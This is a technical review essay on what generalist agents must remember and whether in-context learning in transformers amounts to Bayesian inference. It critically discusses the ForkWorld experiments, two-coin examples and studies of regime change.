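POMDP theory establishes that a belief about the hidden state is enough for acting optimally. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) use two theorems to address the separate question of whether a successful agent must have anything like such a belief.

In their setting, the domain stays fixed within each episode, and the agent never observes it directly. The agent sees the current state and a goal, and the reward for a given goal is the same in every domain. The agent turns its history into a memory, and its action depends only on this memory and the goal. If two histories lead to the same memory, the agent must therefore act the same way after both for a given goal.

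The first theorem, on memory separation, concerns two domains that share a bottleneck. This is a state that any nearly optimal policy reaches, at a particular time in each domain, with probability at least ρ. At the bottleneck, the good actions in one domain must be different from the good actions in the other, and in each domain every good action must be better than every other action by at least g. Suppose that the agent's regret is at most ε for every goal in every domain. Yamin and colleagues prove that the distribution of its memory at the bottleneck must then differ between the two domains by at least

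1 − ε / (ρ γ^s g) − ε / (ρ γ^t g),

where s and t are the times at which it gets there in the two domains, and γ is the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The difference here is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If ε is smaller than half of ρ γ^T g, where T is the latest time allowed for reaching the bottleneck, the bound is positive and the memories must differ.

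The proof bounds the probability of a bad action at the bottleneck. Each such action loses the agent at least g, or γ^t g when discounted to the start. The total expected loss can't exceed ε, so this probability is at most ε / (ρ γ^t g). The agent must therefore choose nearly always from one set of actions in the first domain, and hardly ever from that set in the second. Because its actions depend only on its memory and goal, a large difference in its actions requires at least as large a difference in its memory. For example, with ρ = 1, g = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and negligible discounting, the agent takes a bad action at most 10% of the time in either domain, and the distance is at least 0.8.

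The theorem doesn't assume that the agent updates beliefs or has a variable for the domain, and it implies little about what memory contains. An agent that stored its entire history would satisfy it without inferring anything, as long as the histories differed between domains. And if one action is good enough in both domains, as in cartpole, the theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish them.

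### More goals, more memory

An agent needs to remember more if it doesn't yet know what it will have to do. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) analyses a regulator that receives some data, keeps a summary, and only later finds out which of many "games" it has to play. Suppose that for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one game has different best moves depending on which belief is held. An optimal regulator must then keep a different summary for each belief. If the summary also has to be as small as possible, it must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the system's state given the data.

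The summary has to be small because otherwise the regulator could keep all the raw data and do the inference later. Wentworth's result is about a belief over states, and whether that belief includes causal structure depends on what counts as part of the state. If the only unknown is which of two familiar domains the agent is in, the posterior is a single probability.

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem also uses additional goals, and shows when the environment's dynamics can be decoded from the agent's memory. It assumes a family of test goals whose values depend only on the next state. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 if the agent is in the cell above on the next step and 0 otherwise, so the value of pressing "up" is the probability that it takes the agent there. If the memory is good enough to predict such values for every action to within e, then one can decode the next-state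 probabilities from it to within 2e, plus a term for outcomes that the test goals represent only approximately. With a further stability condition, one can also plan using the decoded probabilities.

This necessity is weaker than it might seem, because it assumes that the agent's memory predicts how likely each action is to lead to each next state. An agent with such a memory has the local dynamics more or less by definition, and competence at the original goals doesn't imply that the agent has one. The assumption must also hold after every possible history, including those that contain no evidence about the domain. If pressing "up" moves the agent up in one domain and down in the other, an agent that hasn't yet pressed anything has the same memory in both. That memory would have to predict that "up" moves the agent up with probability 1 in one domain and probability 0 in the other, so any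 single prediction is wrong by at least one half in one of them.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from competence at goals alone, though in an environment that doesn't change. Richens, Abel and colleagues had proved a theorem about agents that master many goals, and Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomise and can't see the full state. The agent's chance of success must be more than half the best achievable chance, since otherwise it could choose between the two halves of every either-or goal by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser than in the original theorem. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent that handles goals of depth 51, the error is at most about 0.18, compared with 0.1 in the original.

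The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals are about the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. In his proof, an optimal agent chooses on its first move which of two outcomes to aim for, then moves at random. It needs to know the transition probability to make that choice, but it doesn't need to know where it is afterwards. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

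An agent like this must get its knowledge from training or design, before the episode begins, whereas a refitting agent can acquire it afterwards. Theorems about what a competent agent "knows" can therefore mean quite different things depending on when the agent has to know it.

None of these results requires the agent to infer what somebody intervened on or to recover the full causal graph. The separation theorem requires it to recognise which domain it is in, but only as far as the domain affects the best action. The decoding theorem also requires it to know how its own actions change the next state, which is a kind of causal knowledge. That still leaves some arrows undetermined, such as the one between temperature and thermometer in the greenhouse. The agent also doesn't have to infer that anything has changed. It can recognise that the controls are reversed without knowing whether they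 were always that way.

### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues test their theorems in a small grid called ForkWorld. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and reaches a fork after three steps, where one arm leads up and the other down. The goal, which the agent can see, is at the end of one arm, three cells away. The "up" and "down" actions work as named in the normal domain and are reversed in the swapped domain. The agent can't find out which domain it is in until it tries one of these actions at the fork. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end, loses 0.01 for every step and has at most 50 steps.

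The experiment used six kinds of agent, each trained in eight runs of 5,000 episodes. All learn to estimate the value of each action. The memoryless agent sees only its current position and goal. The window agent also sees its last two positions and actions. Two recurrent agents carry a vector of 64 numbers from step to step, and one of them also receives its previous action. The last two agents, one memoryless and one recurrent, are told the domain.

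After training, Yamin and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the domain from each agent's activations at the fork. They also fitted a decoder to predict the next cell from the activations and the chosen action. The decoder's baseline always predicts the most common next cell.

| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, later visits to fork | Decoder error at fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
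| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Three-step window | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Memoryless, told the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe's accuracy was 0.48, about chance, for all four agents that weren't told the domain. This is expected, since nothing in the corridor reveals the domain. The condition of the separation theorem requires an agent's memory to differ between the domains the first time it reaches the fork, so no agent in ForkWorld can meet it unless it is told the domain.

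This holds under the published settings. With a discount factor of 0.99, going one cell the wrong way and coming back lowers the value of an episode by about 0.038. The agent is as likely to try "up" first in one domain as in the other, so in one of them it loses at least half of this on average, or 0.019. The theorem requires regret below about 0.0095, because standing still for a step lowers the value so little that the gap g is small. A coloured sign in the corridor showing which controls were in force would fix the problem. An agent could then go straight to its goal in both domains, but it would have to remember the colour to do so.

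ForkWorld therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem more than the theorem itself. An agent with memory can try one direction and turn back if it was wrong, so it always reaches the goal with only a few extra steps. The window agent mostly learned to do this.

The memoryless agent succeeded less than half the time, although it could have reached half by always pressing the same button at the fork and carrying on. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals at the fork, which kept the agent from settling on an action there. They also state that no memoryless agent can exceed 50%. This is true of agents that don't randomise, such as the ones they tested, but acting at random can sometimes make up for a lack of memory. In an example from Cifuentes, two states look identical but need different actions. A memoryless agent with a fixed rule gets stuck, while one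 that picks actions at random eventually gets through.

The differences among the agents with memory are small. ForkWorld and the trained agents are both deterministic, so an agent either always succeeds or always fails for a given goal and domain. This leaves 32 separate outcomes per agent. The window agent succeeded in 28 of them, and the recurrent agent that also saw its actions succeeded in 25. The recurrent agent that was told the domain also succeeded in 25, so the recurrent agents' failures are probably due more to training than to difficulty inferring the domain.

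The probe's near-perfect accuracy on later visits is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent always reaches its goal and turns back only after a wrong move, then for each goal it returns to the fork in only one domain, because its first move there is the same in both domains and works in just one. If both domains appear among its later visits, each goal corresponds to a different domain, and a probe could get every case right by reading off the goal, which the agent receives as an input. This is less of a problem for agents that wander back and forth. A better test would force the agent into an arm in each domain, whatever its goal, and probe its memory when it returned.

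A lower decoder error doesn't necessarily mean that an agent knows the controls better, because the error also depends on how often the agent visits the fork. Of the three agents that had to rely on memory, the window agent had the highest success rate and the highest decoder error, while the recurrent agent that saw only positions had the lowest success rate and the lowest error, 0.17. These results don't show that knowing the dynamics is of little help. An agent that knows the controls perfectly once it has tried them visits the fork three times over two episodes with the same goal, one in each domain. Two of these are first visits, where nobody could predict the next cell correctly more than half the time, so the decoder averages one error in three visits, or 0.33, which is exactly the window agent's figure. Only the first visit in each episode is unpredictable, so an agent can get a lower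 error by returning to the fork more often than it needs to. The recurrent agent's lower error may well reflect more wandering rather than a better grasp of the controls.

Finally, the agents met both domains throughout training, in equal proportions. To succeed, they only had to identify which of two familiar sets of controls was active, which takes one bit of memory. Yamin and colleagues didn't test them on controls they had never met, such as a set with left and right also swapped. An agent that had only learned to tell the two domains apart would probably fail that test, but one that could work out what each button did from a few moves would still reach its goal.

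## In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

The ForkWorld agents had to work out which of two familiar sets of controls was active. A model that predicts the next item in a sequence has a similar problem when each training sequence comes from one of many tasks and the input doesn't identify which one. The hidden task variable might be the bias of a coin, the weights of a regression or the subject of a document. Training the model to predict well pushes it towards Bayesian inference about this variable, although nobody explicitly programs it to do this.

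### Why log loss favours the Bayesian predictor

Suppose training first draws a task θ with probability P(θ), then a sequence x with probability P(x|θ). The model sees only x. Over all tasks, x appears with probability

ξ(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x|θ),

where the sum runs over the tasks. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the model gives to x, which is the product of its predictions for each item in turn. Its log loss is −log ρ(x). On average, this exceeds the loss of a predictor that uses ξ itself by

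E[log ξ(x) − log ρ(x)] = E[log(ξ(x)/ρ(x))].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between ξ and ρ, and it can't be negative. The reason is that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t (using natural logarithms), so

−KL = E[log(ρ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ E[ρ(x)/ξ(x) − 1] ≤ 0.

The last step holds because averaging ρ/ξ over sequences drawn from ξ adds up the model's probabilities, which total at most 1. Equality requires ρ = ξ, so only the mixture ξ has the lowest expected loss.

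The mixture also adapts to its context. By Bayes' rule, its prediction for the next item is

ξ(past, next) / ξ(past) = Σ P(θ|past) P(next|θ, past).

The right-hand side averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each task by its posterior probability given the past. The left-hand side is a ratio of two sequence frequencies and contains no term for the task. A network that gets this ratio right therefore predicts as if it had a posterior over tasks, whether or not it computes one. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for networks with memory.

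Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, state that a real network can reach ξ only if some setting of its parameters represents ξ and training finds that setting. They also prove that a predictor without memory can't generally approach ξ, however large it is, because the posterior weights depend on the history.

### Two coins

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Each head doubles the odds that a sequence came from the first coin, and each tail divides them by three.

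| Flips so far | P(80% coin) | Prediction for heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Heads, heads | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Ten heads | 0.999 | 0.80 |

A model could also calculate the 0.72 from sequence frequencies, without using any information about the coins. In training, 40% of sequences begin with two heads and 28.8% begin with three, and 0.288 / 0.40 = 0.72.

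Not being told which coin it is costs surprisingly little. The mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it, so its total log loss is at most one bit higher than that of a predictor that knows the coin, however long the sequence. With 16,384 equally likely tasks, the limit is 14 bits. (This assumes that the task stays fixed, and sequences that switch tasks partway cost more.)

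If a coin from outside the training set lands heads 10% of the time, the posterior settles on the 40% coin, the closer of the two, and the prediction stays near 0.4 however many flips follow. A simple counting rule, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), does much better, giving 0.108 after 10 heads in 100 flips.

The counting rule is a form of refitting, and it is also the Bayes-optimal predictor when every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely in training. Recognising a familiar task and refitting to a new one are both Bayesian inference, with different priors. Experiments are needed to find which prior a trained network behaves as if it had. That prior largely determines how the network performs in a new domain.

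### From documents to prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) were the first to interpret in-context learning in language models as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They wanted to explain why a model trained on ordinary text can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their answer is that documents have hidden subjects, which a model has to infer to continue the text. To continue a biography, for example, it has to infer that the text is a biography and that biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists names with nationalities lets the model make the same inference.

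In their formal version, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unobserved states and emits a token from each. A hidden "concept" sets the probabilities of moving between states. A prompt is a series of independent examples that share one concept, with a separator token between them. Prompts are therefore very unusual documents, since a real biography hardly ever goes from "German" straight to another person's name. This is itself a distribution shift from the training documents, so the standard theorems about Bayesian posteriors don't apply.

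Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still work. Each example adds evidence against a wrong concept, equal to the KL divergence between the right and wrong concepts' predictions, summed over the example's tokens. Each unnatural join between examples can add at most a fixed amount of misleading evidence. If the evidence from each example exceeds that amount for every wrong concept, the posterior concentrates on the right concept as examples accumulate, and the model's error falls to the lowest possible level. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in training.

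They tested this on GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, reached 96%. Accuracy generally rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept or when the transitions between their tokens were random. It also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, much as the two-coin predictor fails on a third coin.

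The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, but different accuracy on prompts. This is consistent with the KL argument, which concerns the average loss over the training distribution, where prompts are rare. A model can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from the Bayesian prediction on kinds of sequence that were rare in training, as shifted data often are.

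On tasks drawn from the training distribution, meta-trained agents can closely match Bayes-optimal ones. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on prediction and bandit problems (choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs). They behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation.

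### When models stop recognising and start refitting

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked which prior a transformer learns when it trains on only a sample of the possible tasks. Each task is a vector w of eight regression weights, and a context has up to 16 pairs of an input x and a target y = w·x + noise. They drew M vectors from a normal distribution, trained the transformer only on those, and tested it on both the training vectors and new ones from the same distribution.

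Two predictors serve as references. The first, which is Bayes-optimal for training, knows the M vectors and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the context) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second is ridge regression, which estimates w from the context while shrinking it towards zero, and is optimal if w can be any vector from the normal distribution. In the terms used above, the first recognises a familiar task and the second refits.

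Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recogniser, doing very well on old tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the recogniser itself does. Below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences per task made the transformer more like the recogniser, but above it, more sequences made it more like ridge regression, although the recogniser has the lower training loss. The threshold rose only to about 2^15 tasks in 16 dimensions and 2^16 in 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

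Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it isn't optimal for the M training tasks. This behaviour doesn't contradict the KL derivation, which assumes that the model can represent the optimum and that training finds it. One of those conditions must have failed. A lack of capacity probably isn't the whole explanation, because widening the main model didn't move the threshold, although widening or deepening a smaller model raised it. Raventós and colleagues also blurred the recogniser's M vectors, as if the network had stored them imprecisely, and the transformer still did better on new tasks than the best blurred version.

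A more detailed explanation comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor (the recogniser) and a generalising one (the refitter). The log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing their code and data. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't need a list of tasks. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it. The network then loses its ability to handle new tasks, even as its training loss falls.

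They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs. Averaged over many settings, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the outputs of regression transformers, agreed with 92% of outputs in a classification task, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with outputs in a task of drawing balls from urns. The formula also implies that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. These fits are impressive for three parameters, but they cover sequences from the training tasks, so they are better evidence of which strategy a network uses than of how it will behave in a new domain.

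The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn transformers kept drifting towards memorising even at high task diversity, so the threshold might only mark where the drift becomes too slow to notice. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller regression model for two million steps and saw no reversal above its threshold, though a reversal could still occur with longer training.

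Two strategies are not always enough to describe how a model solves a task. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a task in which in-context learning appeared and then gave way to a hybrid strategy that combines the context with associations stored in the weights.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right. Almost any sensible behaviour is optimal for some prior, so the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian is weak unless researchers fix the prior in advance or find a property that every allowed prior implies.

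### A test that doesn't need to know the prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use one such property, the martingale property. It applies to Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. If we imagine further observations and average the predictor's updated predictions over the possible outcomes, the result must equal its current prediction.

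The two-coin predictor passes. After two heads it gives heads a probability of 0.72. If it generates a third flip for itself, its next prediction will be 0.756 after heads and 0.629 after tails, and

0.72 × 0.756 + 0.28 × 0.629 = 0.72.

A model that fails has changed its prediction on average without receiving any new information.

Falck and colleagues gave language models lists of coin flips with a heads rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, let them continue the lists, and compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. When the models were given 50 flips, their 25-flip continuations mostly fell within the range expected of the Bayesian model, except for GPT-4's at two of the three rates. Their 100-flip continuations fell outside that range more often. With normally distributed numbers, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 deviated clearly from the Bayesian model, while GPT-3.5 did better.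 With sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

They also checked whether the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrinks at the Bayesian rate as flips accumulate. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues recognise that failures on long continuations are weak evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. The failures on short continuations are stronger evidence.

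Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but their results falsify only the narrower hypothesis that these models treat the lists as exchangeable and update accordingly. Order matters in ordinary text, so a Bayesian reader of documents would give some probability to a list of zeros and ones having a pattern or changing partway, and would fail the martingale test too. The KL derivation predicts Bayesian inference for the training distribution, which for a language model is text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why these two models did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips. All of these models are now several generations old.

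### Proofs and implied beliefs

When training does consist of exchangeable tasks, theorists can bound how close a network gets to the Bayesian predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from an identity for squared error:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance measures the uncertainty about the task that remains given the context, and no model can reduce it. After two heads, for example, the two-coin predictor has a posterior variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.0256 for the coin's heads rate. A model that predicts 0.70 instead of the Bayesian 0.72 adds a gap of only 0.0004.

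Their main theorem bounds the Bayes gap, ignoring logarithmic factors, by a constant times

m^(−2a/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

for a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, d is the dimension of an example, and a measures how smooth the Bayesian predictor is. N is the number of training prompts and p is their length. More features let the network approximate the Bayesian predictor more closely, but they also require more data. The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training error, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. In experiments with a standard GPT-2 transformer, a formula of this shape explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas using only N or only p explained 3% and 2%.

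Another of their theorems concerns mixtures of task families, such as linear and nonlinear regression. Under suitable conditions, the error from not knowing the family shrinks exponentially with the number of labelled examples, so the remaining error comes only from the difficulty of learning within the right family.

They also prove that if only the distribution of the inputs changes, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new prompts. The theorem assumes that the distribution of tasks stays the same, so it covers covariate shift among familiar kinds of task but not new kinds of task.

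A trained network's predictions alone can leave its implicit beliefs about the task ambiguous. For example, a 0.6 probability of heads could come from even odds between the 80% and 40% coins, or from certainty about a 60% coin. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish such cases by having the model generate long sequences. If it has learned the two coins, about half of the sequences will have close to 80% heads and the rest close to 40%. If it has learned a single 60% coin, all of them will have close to 60%. Sequences generated from an empty prompt show the model's implied prior, and those generated from a given context show its implied posterior.

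They applied this to transformers trained on urns, regressions and Markov chains (sequences in which each item depends only on the one before). In regression with eight training tasks, the implied prior matched those tasks, and the implied posterior matched the memorising one on contexts from the same tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the posterior moved towards the generalising one. In the urn task, the posterior showed this shift even though comparing predictions at the same context length didn't. With 32 regression tasks, the posterior approached the generalising one during training and later moved back towards the memorising one.

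On regression contexts from new tasks, however, the implied posterior of the model trained on eight tasks matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the model's actual posterior differs from both references or the method fails on these contexts. The method requires the model's own continuations to be at least approximately exchangeable (or to satisfy a similar condition for Markov chains), which nobody has verified for these transformers. Falck and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about using the method on language models. Even where it works, it describes what a model's behaviour implies. Testing whether the network represents the task internally takes other experiments, such as forcing the context through a narrow bottleneck.

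### Outbreaks and mittens

A posterior over hidden tasks need not be about causes. In the regression experiments, w describes how the targets vary with the inputs, and the posterior over w is the same whether or not the inputs cause the targets. The posterior is an inference about causes only if the tasks differ by interventions and the predictions remain correct for interventions that never occurred in training.

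The ward with the skin infection shows why the second condition matters. Suppose again that infection causes scratching, with the same scratching rates as before. A model trains on many wards that differ only in the size of an outbreak, with every infection rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. It learns to predict each patient's test result from which patients in the ward scratch. The tasks differ by interventions on infection, and the Bayes-optimal predictor infers the infection rate from the share of patients who scratch. This predictor works well even at infection rates that no training ward had, much as ridge regression works for new vectors.

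Now suppose everybody in a ward with no outbreak wears mittens, so nobody scratches, and 10% of the patients are infected. After seeing 100 patients who don't scratch, the predictor infers that the infection rate is tiny and estimates a 0.14% chance that the next patient is infected. The predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior allows only for outbreaks, not for mittens.

Better optimisation can't fix this, because the optimal predictor depends only on how often each sequence appears in training. Suppose scratching actually causes infection, and both the rate of scratching and its effect vary between wards in a way that produces the same records. The KL derivation then gives the same predictor, which still predicts 0.14% in the mitten ward, but the true figure would be 1.4% instead of 10%. Adding mitten wards to the training data would correct the prediction in either case,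 but the mitten ward would then be a familiar task for the model to recognise.

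## Sequences that switch without warning

In the tasks described so far, the hidden task stays the same throughout the context. A shift can also occur partway through, so that some earlier examples describe conditions that no longer hold. The model then has to infer the new conditions and determine how much of its context still applies.

### Coins that change their bias

Genewein and colleagues studied sequences of coin flips in which the bias changes abruptly at unmarked moments. Each stretch has its own bias, independent of the others. Within a stretch, the best estimate of the probability of heads is (heads + ½) / (flips + 1), given the distribution from which they drew the biases. Both counts start at the beginning of the current stretch, and the hard part is working out where that was.

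Suppose a sequence of eight flips either uses one coin throughout or switches to a fresh coin after the fourth flip, with equal probability. After three heads, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.875. After a fourth head it drops to 0.7, the average of 0.9 for the old coin and 0.5 for a fresh one. It drops because a switch is now possible, even though there is no evidence of one yet. If the fifth flip is tails, the probability that the coin was switched rises to 5/6, because a fresh coin was five times as likely to land tails as the old one. The estimate for heads then falls to 1/3, whereas a predictor that ignored the possibility of a switch would still give 0.75.

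Two exact Bayesian predictors do this calculation for longer sequences, with different assumptions about when switches happen. Partition tree weighting (PTW) assumes that a sequence switches at its midpoint with probability one half, that each resulting half switches at its own midpoint with the same probability, and so on. Half of all sequences then have no switch, but sequences of 256 flips have four on average. The other predictor, LIN, assumes that a switch can follow any flip, with probability 1/(2s) after the current coin has produced s flips.

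Genewein and colleagues trained recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to predict the next flip in sequences of 256, with ten random initialisations of each. They measured regret as the extra log loss compared with a predictor that always knows the current bias. Even the exact Bayesian predictors have some regret, because they must infer the bias from the flips.

| When switches happen | Reference predictor | Networks trained on this pattern |
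|---|---|---|
| Every 20 flips | One told the switching times | Quite reliably matched it |
| At midpoints, as PTW assumes | PTW | Best runs nearly matched it; plain recurrent networks did slightly worse |
| With probability 1/(2s), as LIN assumes | LIN | All runs matched it almost exactly |
| After stretches of random length, 1 to 256 flips | LIN (not optimal here) | Did better than LIN |

The first row shows that a model can adapt to an unannounced shift without detecting it. When switches come every 20 flips, a network only has to learn to count flips to predict each switch. In the other rows, it has to use the outcomes of the flips.

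When Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on switching patterns absent from training, the networks largely kept the assumptions they had learned. Those trained on LIN's pattern performed almost exactly like LIN on stretches of random length. Those trained on PTW's pattern did slightly better than PTW itself. The ones that had matched PTW most closely in training seemed to be the least robust, so matching it less closely can evidently help when its assumption is wrong.

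Longer sequences also exposed these assumptions. The networks' performance degraded gradually on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, and the LSTMs' degraded least. In one sequence of 512 flips that never switched, an LSTM trained on PTW's pattern fell behind PTW mostly around flips 128 and 384. Flip 128 was the midpoint of its training sequences, so the LSTM was probably hedging against a switch, much like the predictor that drops to 0.7 after four heads.

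### Two regressions and an unknown change point

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used linear regressions instead of coins. Each sequence consists of pairs of an input x and a target y, where y = w₁·x + noise up to a hidden change point and y = w₂·x + noise after it. Both weight vectors are drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

If the change came after pair k, the best predictor for the new conditions is ridge regression on the pairs after k. Since k is unknown, the Bayesian predictor averages over the candidates:

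ŷ = Σ αₖ (μₖ·x).

Here μₖ is the ridge estimate from the pairs after k, and αₖ is the posterior probability that the change came at k. This formula assumes the change has already happened. Before then, the average also needs a term for the case where the old weights still apply.

Dudley and colleagues compute αₖ from the likelihood of the pairs after k alone, arguing that the terms for earlier pairs cancel. They don't cancel, because each k divides the sequence at a different place. For example, if four heads are followed by four tails and every bias is equally likely for each coin, the probability of the whole sequence is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 if the switch came after the fourth flip, and 1/105 × 1/3 = 1/315 if it came after the sixth. The earlier switch is about 13 times as likely. Counting only the flips after the switch would make the later one look more likely, at 1/3 against 1/5. The theorem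 still holds, because the transformer they construct already retrieves the information needed to correct the mistake.

The construction has four layers:

1. The first layer attends equally to all earlier pairs, which gives running averages of the products of inputs and targets. Multiplying by the position turns these into running totals.
2. The second layer has one attention head for each candidate change point. Each head retrieves the running total at its candidate, and subtracting this from the latest total leaves the sums for the pairs after the candidate, much as two odometer readings give the length of a trip.
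3. The last two layers compute a ridge estimate and a posterior probability for each candidate, and average the predictions.

The transformer can compute the missing likelihood terms from the totals up to each candidate change point, which the second layer already retrieves. With enough units, it can approximate the Bayesian prediction as closely as desired. The number of heads grows with the number of candidates, so a transformer that receives the exact change point needs only one head for this step. The theorem covers a single change between linear tasks. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

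To see what transformers learn in practice, Dudley and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on sequences of 30 pairs, with the change point anywhere from 10 to 20, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with the change point at 12. One version received no information about the change point, one received its range, one received its exact position in advance, and one received notice of it only after it had passed. The first two versions were effectively the same, because training on change points from 10 to 20 already provides the range.

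Before the change, the version with advance knowledge had the lowest error, because the others had to allow for the possibility that the weights had already changed. If the first 12 pairs all fit the old weights, the change could come after any pair from 12 to 20, so there is a one in nine chance that pair 13 follows the new weights. The expected target under unknown new weights is zero, so the best prediction is 8/9 of what the old weights give. If the first 20 pairs all fit the old weights, the change must come next, and the best prediction for pair 21 is zero. A model with no explicit information about the change can therefore drop the old weights at the right moment without having detected the change.

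All versions made larger errors right after the change. The version with advance knowledge did about as well as possible with no examples of the new task. The other three did much worse because they still relied on the old weights. The version that learned of the change afterwards caught up after one pair, and the two that had to infer it needed several more. Dudley and colleagues report that the largest errors were almost ten times those of a predictor with no examples. This is odd because, with independent weights of equal spread, the optimal hedging predictor should have less than twice the error of a predictor with no examples. The experiment may therefore have differed from the theoretical setting.

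The transformer that received only the range closely tracked the Bayesian average, and the one with advance knowledge closely matched ridge regression on the current task. Results were similar when the sequences were trajectories of a linear dynamical system. These comparisons cover only predictions, so they don't establish whether the trained networks compute anything like the four-layer construction.

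### Reusing old data after a change

Discarding the old examples is the best policy only if they contain no information about the new task. In another experiment, Dudley and colleagues made the new weights roughly the negative of the old ones, so an old weight of 3 became about −3. The ideal predictor estimates the old weights, reverses their signs, and uses the result as its starting point for the new task. A transformer given the change point in advance closely matched this predictor, so it was using the old examples to make predictions for the new task.

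This transformer had learned something about how the two domains are related, which neither a simple forgetting rule nor refitting on new examples alone would provide. But the relationship was the same in every training sequence, so the network could learn it as a regularity without learning what reversed the signs. If the new weights were half the old ones, the same starting point would be badly wrong. Because the model received the change point in advance, this experiment doesn't show whether it could detect a change and reuse the old data at the same time.

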